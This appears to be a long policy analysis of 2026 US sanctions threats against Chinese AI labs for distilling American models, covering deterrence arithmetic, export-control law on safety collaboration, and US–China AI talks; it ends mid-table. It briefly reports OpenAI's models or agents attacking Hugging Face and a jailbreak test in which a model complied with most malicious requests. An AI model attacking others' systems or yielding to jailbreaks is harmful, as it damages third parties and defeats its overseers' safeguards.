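Sanctions deter unauthorised distillation only if a laboratory expects to lose more from the punishment than it gains from the copied answers. Put simply, a laboratory has a financial reason to copy if:

benefit of copying > probability of punishment × cost of punishment

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a distillation campaign would save a laboratory $100 million in computing power and staff time. The laboratory thinks it has a 20 per cent chance of being punished, which would cost it $100 million a year for six years. The expected penalty is 0.2 × $600 million = $120 million, which is more than the saving, so copying isn't worthwhile. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption, and copying becomes worthwhile.

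| Situation | Benefit | Chance of punishment | Cost of punishment | Expected penalty | Does copying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-year penalty | $100m | 20% | $600m | $120m | No |
| Relief after one year if the laboratory stops | $100m | 20% | $100m | $20m | Yes |
| Laboratory already on the Entity List | $100m | 20% | $200m | $40m | Yes |
| Chip controls make copying more valuable | $150m | 20% | $600m | $120m | Yes |

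A laboratory that can get relief by stopping risks only one year of penalties, so it has little reason to avoid copying in the first place. Once the government has imposed penalties, however, reversible ones give the laboratory more reason to stop. Stopping after a year saves it $500 million, and it gives up only the $100 million it would gain from another campaign. If it could not shorten the penalty, it would lose the whole $600 million whatever it did, and might as well keep copying. Just Security favours reversible penalties because the aim is to change conduct, but other laboratories may conclude that a first offence costs little. To deter them in this example, the government would have to withhold relief for more than five years, which would leave it little to bargain with.

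A company already on the Entity List has less to lose. BIS listed Zhipu in 2025 over military modernisation, so threatening to list it for distillation would achieve nothing. Washington would have to threaten a harsher penalty, such as blocking sanctions (the extra $200 million in the table), or offer to take Zhipu off the list.

Chip controls can make distillation more valuable, because training on answers from another company's model saves a laboratory some of the computing it would otherwise need. Just Security describes distillation as one of several ways Chinese companies have adapted to chip restrictions. However, IAPS points out that advanced chips also help a laboratory distil on a larger scale and use the answers. A severe shortage could therefore reduce the benefit. The laboratories with the most to gain are probably those that have some advanced chips but not enough.

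The probability of punishment has been low so far. By early December 2026, Washington had not sanctioned any leading Chinese laboratory for distillation, despite the warnings in April and July. Moonshot's reported switch to distilling Google's and Meta's models suggests that the threats had not deterred it. The president can use his freedom to withhold sanctions as a bargaining tool, but laboratories can see that trade talks may stop him from imposing them, so they think punishment is less likely.

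Technical safeguards instead reduce the benefit of copying. They also require less proof than sanctions, because Anthropic can close a suspicious account without establishing who is behind it. Safeguards have reportedly slowed Zhipu and Moonshot, while the threat of sanctions does not appear to have slowed either company.

### Open or closed weights?

A shortage of chips gives a lab a reason to publish its models' weights. Three days after unveiling Kimi K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that publishing the weights made practical sense because other organisations could then run K3 on their own computers. Moonshot published them on 27 July, five days after the White House accused it of distilling Claude.

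Releasing open weights also protects a laboratory against some sanctions, because Americans can still use the weights if the laboratory is placed on the Entity List. Every company that builds on the model then has a reason to oppose stronger measures. This is a large group. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads over a year from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

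Publishing a model's weights makes it harder to charge for the model. Moonshot requires large commercial users of K3 to buy a licence, which *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) presents as part of a shift towards sustainable revenue. If a lab expected blocking sanctions to cut off licence income from Americans, it might give its weights away to keep its foreign users, or close its models and concentrate on customers in China. Chinese labs were publishing weights well before the threats of 2026, so sanctions are at most one reason for their openness.

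### Chips, headquarters and the state

According to Constantin, Zhipu, which is on the Entity List, has gone further in adopting Chinese chips than Moonshot, which is not. Two companies are limited evidence, but the difference is consistent with their incentives. Adapting software to unfamiliar chips is expensive, so a lab will put it off while it can still rent Nvidia chips.

Once a laboratory has paid to switch to Chinese chips, it has less to fear from later export controls. If the switch cut the six-year penalty in the example from $600 million to $400 million, the expected penalty would fall to $80 million, and copying would be profitable again. The switch also has a continuing cost. The Business Times says that the new chip rule and the safeguards against distillation threaten a key advantage of Chinese companies, which is that they can build competitive models much more cheaply than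 American companies can.

The November rule on remote access gives labs a reason to move abroad, because it depends on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A lab that moved its parent company to Singapore might be able to rent large numbers of chips again. But BIS can list a company in any country, as it did with Megaspeed. The move would not restore access to Claude if the lab were still majority-owned by entities headquartered in China, because Anthropic also refuses such customers.

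The Chinese government may also object to a developer leaving China. The start-up Manus, which makes AI agents, moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry opened a review of the deal. The government would probably resist harder if a developer as prominent as Moonshot tried to leave.

A lab that loses foreign customers, investors and suppliers has to rely more on Chinese ones, including the state. It might then accept government or military contracts it would otherwise have avoided, which would give Washington better grounds for calling it a military company. There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Zhipu had close ties to Tsinghua University before BIS listed it, and it later raised money on the Hong Kong stock market, so its history doesn't show that the listing made it more dependent on the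 state.

### Safety testing and disclosure

The accused laboratories had weaker safeguards than American ones before the threats of 2026. gu-log (2026), summarising an essay that Anthropic published in May, cites tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body. When testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, so the difference can't be a reaction to sanctions over distillation.

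Sanctions give labs little reason to make their models safer, because none of the proposed penalties depends on how safe a model is. A lab that doubled its safety testing would face the same listing as one that did none. Testing also takes computing power and staff, which are harder to spare when chips are scarce.

The effect on disclosure is less clear. A report on how a laboratory trained its model could give BIS evidence about the chips it used, and the standard for listing is low enough that a few details might matter. But a laboratory accused of copying also has a reason to show how it developed its model. Moonshot published a technical report and parts of its training infrastructure along with K3's weights, despite such an accusation. A company that expected sanctions whatever it published would have less reason to be cautious.

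### How American laboratories protect their models

In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that no other frontier developer had gone as far. Just Security reports that Anthropic has built classifiers to detect suspicious traffic and tightened identity checks on the kinds of account that distillers use most. The company is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training.

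Stricter limits can inconvenience honest users. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the company's staff tried to defend it with closed American models, but those models' safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told this story to the UN Security Council in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Slow or intrusive identity checks could similarly send customers to Chinese models.

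When one company improves its defences, distillers may move to another, as Moonshot reportedly did. American developers would therefore benefit from warning each other about suspicious accounts. They could do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But Just Security cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that the forum's members shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

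Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Courts judge many of these agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs their benefits against the harm to competition. According to Just Security, sharing technical signs of fraudulent accounts would probably pass this test, but cautious company lawyers may want more certainty. The Law Reform Institute has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for a joint statement on AI like the one they issued in 2014, in which they said that antitrust law shouldn't be "a roadblock" to legitimate sharing about cybersecurity. Congress added statutory protection for cybersecurity sharing the next year, and the institute wants it to do the same for AI.

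An agreement to slow down AI development is legally riskier because it could deprive customers of better products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) describes a September lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers. AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

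Evan Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Lawyers and economists were still arguing about this in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown needed special legal protection. Sharing information about fraudulent accounts doesn't require a slowdown, so the agencies could address it separately.

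### Who gains from sanctions?

American developers have a commercial interest in sanctions on cheaper rivals. Xinhua says K3 costs a third as much to use as Claude Fable 5 and is about as good at coding. Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories that distil American models and publish the results are in effect subsidising the world's AI users at American developers' expense. A measure that stopped Americans from using the Chinese models would bring some customers back to American developers.

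Anthropic replies that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for everyone else. Chhabra called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor Washington could control. Anthropic also worries that anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights and use the model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. That danger exists whether or not the developer copied anything.

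Anthropic sometimes acts against its commercial interest, as when it turns away Chinese-owned customers. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls also forced it to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks that summer. Its security argument therefore seems sincere, at least for chips. Restrictions on American use of Chinese open models deserve more suspicion, because they would directly increase American developers' sales. The government should have its own evidence before imposing them.

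### Would a larger lead make AI safer?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that export controls could give American companies time to work on safety. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead, it might use six months of that lead to make sure its systems were safe. He admitted that the plan might not work.

Critics think that trying to gain such a lead would make both countries hurry. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises racing towards human-level AI while using export controls to hold China back. If the Chinese government feared permanent inferiority, it might spend more on AI and tolerate more risk.

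A formal model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) helps to show what the disagreement depends on. It assumes that:

- several teams are competing to build the first very powerful AI;
- each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ;
- each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety);
- the team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down;
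- the winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster; and
- success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

Enmity, written e, is 0 when a team doesn't care who succeeds and 1 when it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage over the runner-up Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up therefore holds back as long as:

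s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ Δ ÷ e

The leader will be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses s = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1. Both sides of the argument about sanctions are in this formula. A larger lead makes the leader safer, but more enmity makes it less safe. Again with invented numbers:

| Situation | Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (s) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
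| Before sanctions | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Larger lead, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Larger lead, somewhat more enmity | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Larger lead, much more enmity | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |

In this model, sanctions reduce the danger only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. Nobody has measured how much sanctions affect enmity, so we can't tell from the model whether sanctions help.

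The risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know about each other's capabilities and their own. With μ and enmity both at 1, two teams have a 50 per cent chance of disaster if they know nobody's capability, including their own, and a 67 per cent chance if all capabilities are public. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. Forcing a laboratory out of the race would therefore reduce the risk in these cases, while published weights and public rankings could increase it. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

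Because each team's capability is fixed, the model leaves out some of what critics fear most: that sanctions will lead a government to spend more, or a laboratory to learn to manage without American chips. In the model, every team also has the same enmity towards every other, although Anthropic presumably minds losing to OpenAI less than losing to a Chinese laboratory.

In the model, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest rival, and the top American laboratory's nearest rival is usually American. In July 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's K3 third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Sanctions on Moonshot would not have widened Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. A lead over China gives American laboratories time for safety only if they agree not to use that time to race each other, and antitrust law may prevent such an agreement.

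### What the laboratories said and did in 2026

Many employees of the American companies shared this view. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which said that competition put each company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development.

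The companies' leaders followed in September. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI developers had to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

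They called for a slowdown when their lead over China was probably a few months, far less than the two years in Amodei's earlier example, so they did not need a large lead to do so. Sam Altman told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again. Roytburg says this undercuts the industry's claim to be trapped in a race.

Calling for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026) accused the US companies making these calls of expanding their computing power and preparing new models, and said their real aim was to protect their market dominance. The newspaper speaks for the Chinese state, but Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also thought that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Anthropic's clearest concrete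 step was to give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', which makes promises easier to check but doesn't itself slow development.

Amodei still wanted to preserve the American lead. In November, Amodei (2026) called for safety coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

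On the Chinese side, the pressure has so far caused delays and a search for substitutes, neither of which is evidence that the companies cut their safety testing. The events of 2026 don't confirm that sanctions make Chinese laboratories reckless, though the fear is plausible.

American laboratories may also have more room to slow down than they think. *America First* speculates that if Chinese models depend heavily on released American models, a slowdown in American releases would slow China too, and American laboratories would keep their lead. Stopping distillation would probably widen that lead at first, but Chinese laboratories would then depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would slow them less.

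## What safety contact with a sanctioned developer stays legal?

Amodei's plan to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls would require American and Chinese developers to exchange information. US law generally allows this if the Chinese developer is not on any list. An Entity List designation does not affect open research but can restrict confidential exchanges. Blocking sanctions would forbid most joint work unless OFAC licensed it. As of early December 2026, Zhipu was on the Entity List, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax faced neither measure.

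The table assumes that the work is civilian and nobody sends chips. The last column is the least certain, because Congress wrote the sanctions exemptions long before anyone tested AI models.

| Activity | Partner on no list | Partner on the Entity List | Blocked partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety paper together | Yes | Yes, if the authors are free to publish everything | Probably not without an OFAC licence |
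| Sharing unpublished test results | Generally yes | Probably yes for scores, but methods may need a BIS licence | Possibly, if the report already exists |
| Running a joint evaluation | Generally yes | Yes with public models and tests, but private ones may need a BIS licence | Not without an OFAC licence |
| Warning of a dangerous incident | Yes | Yes, but a detailed fix may need a BIS licence | Probably, but not helping with repairs |

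### Published information and fundamental research

The EAR cover information only if it counts as software or "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, make, operate or repair a product. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* confirms that other information falls outside the rules. An American laboratory could therefore probably tell Zhipu that its model had helped with 12 of 100 dangerous requests. The software that ran the test, or instructions for retraining the model to refuse, would be more likely to need a licence. Showing such material to a foreign visitor in a Californian office can also count as an export.

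Section 734.7 excludes published information, meaning information available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting a paper on a public website or presenting it at a conference that any interested person can attend counts as publishing it. The exclusion also covers drafts that authors send to co-authors, editors or reviewers, including foreign ones, if the authors intend to make the work public once a journal or conference accepts it.

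Section 734.8 excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared widely. The researchers must not have accepted restrictions on it for commercial or national security reasons. The exclusion still applies if a sponsor checks a draft for its own confidential information or the researchers briefly delay publication to protect a patent.

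Suppose Northlake, the imaginary Beijing laboratory, is on the Entity List but not blocked. Its staff and an American university write a paper on detecting models that deceive their testers. They can exchange drafts and publish the results without a licence. But if an American company gives the team its private testing software, the software isn't exempt just because the team uses it for fundamental research. BIS also says that research isn't fundamental if a partner restricts publication of the methods, even if everyone is free to publish the results.

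This is awkward for safety research, which sometimes has to keep its methods secret. If researchers discover a way to make models give bioweapon advice, they may want to publish the finding and withhold the technique. Once they decide to withhold it, the technique becomes subject to the EAR if it counts as technology or software, and the university may need a licence to send it to Northlake. It would not need a licence to post the technique online for everyone, which would be far more dangerous. The EAR let researchers voluntarily submit a paper for US government review before publication without losing the exclusion, as long as they follow the outcome.

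Warnings raise the same problem. An American company could lawfully tell Northlake that one of its models was attacking other people's computers and should be shut down, but step-by-step instructions for fixing the flaw might count as technology under the EAR. The EAR's special controls on hacking tools exempt information that people exchange to fix a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. That exemption lifts only the special controls, so a listing that covered everything subject to the EAR would probably still apply.

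If Northlake were on no list, the company could usually send it the technical details too. Most information about AI models is classed as EAR99, which means it is subject to the EAR but not on the government's list of specially controlled goods and technology. Sending EAR99 items to a civilian company in China rarely requires a licence, but it does if the sender knows they are for a weapons programme or military intelligence.

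### Joint evaluations

The simplest joint evaluation uses a model whose weights are already public. American and British officials tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, and the EAR would not have stopped them from comparing results with Moonshot, its developer. Americans may also test Zhipu's published GLM models, even though Zhipu is on the Entity List.

Testing a closed American model is harder. The partners would need the developer's consent, and Anthropic refuses Chinese-owned customers. The government can also restrict access without warning. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser's *Will the New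 Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) says Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The department lifted the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

The letter's legal basis was doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog points out that a user clearly receives each of a model's answers, but the letter restricted the models themselves, and BIS had said that potential access to something isn't a release of it. A court might have agreed with this objection, but the letter lasted only 18 days. A similar letter could halt a joint evaluation long before a judge ruled on the letter's legality.

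Sending a partner the model's unpublished weights would be riskier still. The AI Diffusion Rule had given some weights their own export classification, but Morrison Foerster says the November rule removed it. Even without that classification, unpublished weights are not exempt from the EAR, and an American developer would probably need a licence to send them to Zhipu.

An evaluation run in a foreign data centre also has to fit within the November limit on computing power for Chinese customers. Most tests need far fewer than the 757 H100s allowed. But the limit applies to all of the data centre's Chinese customers combined, so even a small test could push a site over the limit if it was already close.

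### Standards-related activities

Section 734.10 allows companies to share some unpublished technology while they write a technical standard. A standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for products or processes, for common and repeated use. The exclusion covers developing, revising and applying a standard, and checking whether products conform to it. It has two conditions:

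- the technology or software must be EAR99, on the control list for anti-terrorism reasons only, or in a few permitted categories, mostly to do with encryption; and
- the standard must be public, or the participants must intend to publish it.

Only the standard has to be public, so American companies and Zhipu could write a common procedure for testing whether models help with cyberattacks, and show each other EAR99 test methods that they never published. The exclusion would not cover a private exchange that was never meant to produce a standard, or one about restricted chip designs.

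BIS created this exclusion because its decision to put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 left American engineers unsure whether they could still discuss technology in standards bodies that had Huawei staff as members. *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List* says that BIS received questions about this and issued its first rule to clarify the matter on 18 June 2020. BIS broadened the exclusion in July 2024. By then its stated aim, in *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, was to stop export controls "and associated compliance concerns" from impeding American companies' leadership in standards.

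### Why blocking sanctions reach further

The EAR control the supply of goods, software and technology, but they restrict Americans' other activities only in a few fields, such as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and military intelligence. Blocking sanctions also bar services. Suppose an American researcher advises Northlake on how to design a safety test, using only ideas from published papers. She needs no licence if Northlake is on the Entity List, but if it is blocked, her advice is probably an illegal service, even if she gives it free.

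The exemption for informational materials generally covers only finished work, not substantial changes an American makes to a blocked party's work. An American may therefore legally send Northlake a finished report, but may not write the next one with Northlake. A short warning would probably be safe under this exemption or the one for personal communications, but following it with a week of technical help would not. Governments can also pass on warnings, since sanctions programmes normally allow US officials to carry out official business.

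OFAC has reopened scientific contact before. In 2003 it told the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that publishes journals, that editing papers by Iranian authors was a service that required a licence. OFAC relented in 2004 after protests. In December of that year, after publishers had sued, it issued general licences that let Americans collaborate with authors in Iran, Cuba and Sudan and edit their work. The licences largely excluded those countries' governments but not their universities.

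A general licence for AI safety could similarly permit joint papers, exchanges of test results and help with incidents. It would be most useful if OFAC issued it on the day it blocked the laboratory, because an application for an individual licence can take months. If the laboratory were also on the Entity List, BIS would still require its own licence for restricted items. OFAC and BIS would need to coordinate, since the escalation plan in Just Security would put the same laboratories on both agencies' lists.

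### Institutions that go further than the law

Two weeks after Huawei's listing in May 2019, it emerged that the IEEE had barred the company's employees from editing or reviewing papers for its journals. They could still be members and submit their own papers. A professor at Peking University resigned from two IEEE editorial boards in protest, and the China Computer Federation suspended cooperation with one of the IEEE's societies. The IEEE lifted the ban within days, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. The ban was probably never necessary, because the EAR already excluded manuscripts that authors sent to foreign reviewers intending to publish them.

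In March 2026 a similar dispute broke out over NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* reports that the organisers published a handbook on 23 March with a link to OFAC's sanctions search tool. The tool includes companies that are not blocked, such as those on the NS-CMIC List. Americans may not buy shares in those companies, but they may review their papers. Researchers feared that NeurIPS would reject work from every company in the tool.

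On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) said it would stop funding trips to the conference and redirect the money to others that respected Chinese academics' rights, according to Baptista. NeurIPS apologised soon afterwards. NeurIPS (2026) blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers and said the tool covered "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than NeurIPS had to follow. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that CAST still would not count papers accepted at NeurIPS 2026 when assessing scientists' work, and that some Chinese researchers were unsure whether to submit.

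The corrected policy, NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, applies only to blocked parties, but it may still be too broad. It treats peer review, editing and publishing as forbidden services, which is a cautious reading given OFAC's retreat in 2004. It also excludes anyone NeurIPS reasonably believes is "affiliated with" a blocked party, though OFAC does not automatically block a company's employees or its minority-owned affiliates. The policy also wrongly places OFAC in the State Department instead of the Treasury.

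Universities and laboratories have also begun screening ordinary contact. Harvard's *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025) tells staff that an export can include sharing presentations, course materials or training with someone abroad. This warning is sensible, but staff who read only that could think the law is stricter than it is, since the EAR exclude published information and the content of regular university courses. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Considerations for Entities on BIS Entity List* is more precise. The laboratory reviews visits, lectures and collaborations with listed organisations to check whether they would require controlled technology or fall outside fundamental research. If so, it can apply for a licence and add safeguards instead of ending the work.

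Excessive caution is understandable because an institution that wrongly allows an exchange risks a large fine, while one that wrongly forbids it usually loses only a collaboration. The IEEE and NeurIPS quickly reversed their decisions because thousands of researchers noticed and objected. A company lawyer who privately advises against sharing test results with Zhipu faces no such pressure, so the problem is probably worse than the public cases suggest.

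### A carve-out for safety

A Just Security article proposes that any Entity List designation of DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax include "a narrow carve-out for AI safety and risk dialogues", modelled on section 734.10, to avoid accidentally cutting off legitimate safety work. The article doesn't draft the carve-out's text, and its effect would depend largely on how closely BIS followed section 734.10.

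A close copy would let American companies share unpublished EAR99 test methods with a listed laboratory, as long as the participants were working towards a public document. That would cover work on common safety guidelines, though the existing exclusion already covers much of this. It would not cover a confidential dialogue that produced no document, or urgent help with a dangerous model. To include those, BIS would have to replace the publication condition with another limit, perhaps restricting the carve-out to certain subjects, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, or to government-approved meetings.

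The main objection is that safety techniques can also make models more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) contrasts them with permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, which could benefit both the United States and the Soviet Union. One of the report's examples of a technique with both effects is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Developers use it both to make models refuse dangerous requests and to make them more useful. A listed laboratory could join a safety dialogue mainly to learn such methods.

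BIS could reduce this risk by covering test results, evaluation methods and incident reports but not training methods. It should probably exclude model weights explicitly, because they have no classification of their own and may now count as EAR99. A narrow version would still deny a laboratory some of the help it most needed in an emergency, since repairing a dangerous model may require retraining it.

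No version of the carve-out would allow sales of advanced chips, and an exception in the EAR would not authorise services to a laboratory that OFAC later blocked. The carve-out might help most by reassuring cautious lawyers about exchanges that are already legal. BIS could include it in the listing notice, so that researchers would not face the 13-month wait for an answer that Huawei's American partners did.

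## What happened to the US–China AI talks as sanctions mounted?

Sanctions on a laboratory don't stop the two governments from talking. During 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed AI more often and at a higher level than they had under President Biden. Over the same months, Washington threatened China's leading laboratories and penalised other Chinese companies.

| Date | Step | Type |
|---|---|---|
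| 14 May 2024 | Officials hold the first AI talks, in Geneva | Diplomacy |
| 16 January 2025 | BIS lists Zhipu | Enforcement |
| 23 April 2026 | White House memo promises to punish distillation | Threat |
| 13–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to new AI talks | Diplomacy |
| 22 July 2026 | Officials accuse Moonshot and threaten sanctions | Threat |
| 8 September 2026 | Three US agencies accuse six Chinese companies | Accusation |
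| 20 September 2026 | Bessent and He Lifeng discuss AI in New York | Diplomacy |
| 23–25 September 2026 | Washington summit sets up a dialogue and an incident channel | Diplomacy |
| 19 October 2026 | State Department sanctions five Chinese entities | Enforcement |
| 16 November 2026 | BIS announces its rule on remote access to chips | Enforcement |
| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi discuss AI in Shenzhen | Diplomacy |
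| 23 November 2026 | BIS lists Megaspeed, Alibaba's subsidiary Apex and five others | Enforcement |

Each of the three Trump–Xi meetings in 2026 went ahead less than a month after a new American threat, accusation or restriction.

### From Geneva to Beijing

Biden and Xi had agreed to the Geneva talks at their November 2023 summit in California. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who later testified to the Senate for Anthropic, led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. The governments issued separate accounts and no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions, which by then included two rounds of chip controls.

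The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office, though he and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The change of president probably did more than enforcement to end the talks.

The subject came up again during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when Bessent told CNBC that the delegations were discussing guardrails for AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that they planned a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent added that China wanted the talks because the United States was ahead.

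Chinese officials described the result more modestly. On 19 May a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date, participants or agenda. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) had asked whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation, but the summit achieved only the first.

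### The threats of July

On 21 July Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described them as the first on AI under Trump. Bessent was to lead the American delegation, but Quartz (2026) reported that the governments had not yet settled the dates, the other participants or the agenda.

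The next day the White House accused the Chinese laboratory Moonshot of distilling Claude, and Bessent, who was also in charge of the safety talks, threatened sanctions.

Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told Reuters that the effect of the threatened sanctions would depend on how many Chinese companies Washington targeted and how it punished them, but that China's retaliation had "the potential to scuttle" both the planned AI dialogue and the September summit (BNN Bloomberg). A few days later, Asia Times (2026) predicted that the risks of advanced models and the protection of intellectual property would top the summit's agenda. It also reported that some Chinese commentators thought Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing the race.

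Washington imposed no sanctions on the leading laboratories before the summit, but it widened its accusations. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the agencies also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, which brought the state into a dispute that had mostly concerned companies. Beijing called the accusation "groundless", but its negotiators still came to New York 12 days later.

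### The New York talks

Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang on 20 September, in offices borrowed from JPMorgan. They mostly discussed trade, but Bessent also proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes him as wanting "a shared vision of common goals and common threats".

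Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment. In *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Stanciuc (2026) calls these controls the issue Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. She also cites an earlier Nikkei report that the Americans planned to raise cyberattacks by AI and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Li said only that the talks had been "not bad", and China did not immediately accept the proposed alert system.

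China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two sides had held "their first dialogue on AI" under the mechanism for economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). The two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva, but at a separate meeting of security officials and diplomats, whereas the New York talks were part of a trade negotiation.

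### What did the Washington summit agree?

Presidents Trump and Xi publicly disagreed about whether AI needed limits. Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. A few hours later, standing beside him, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

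The governments then published separate lists of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has three sentences on AI. The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI". The next exchange would take place in November 2026. They also agreed to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

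The White House's version is nearly the same. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes its fact sheet as saying the countries had "established" the dialogue, and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout.

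Neither text gives the channel's rules. The table lists what officials had said about the channel and what was still unresolved in mid-November.

| Question | What officials had said | What was still open |
|---|---|---|
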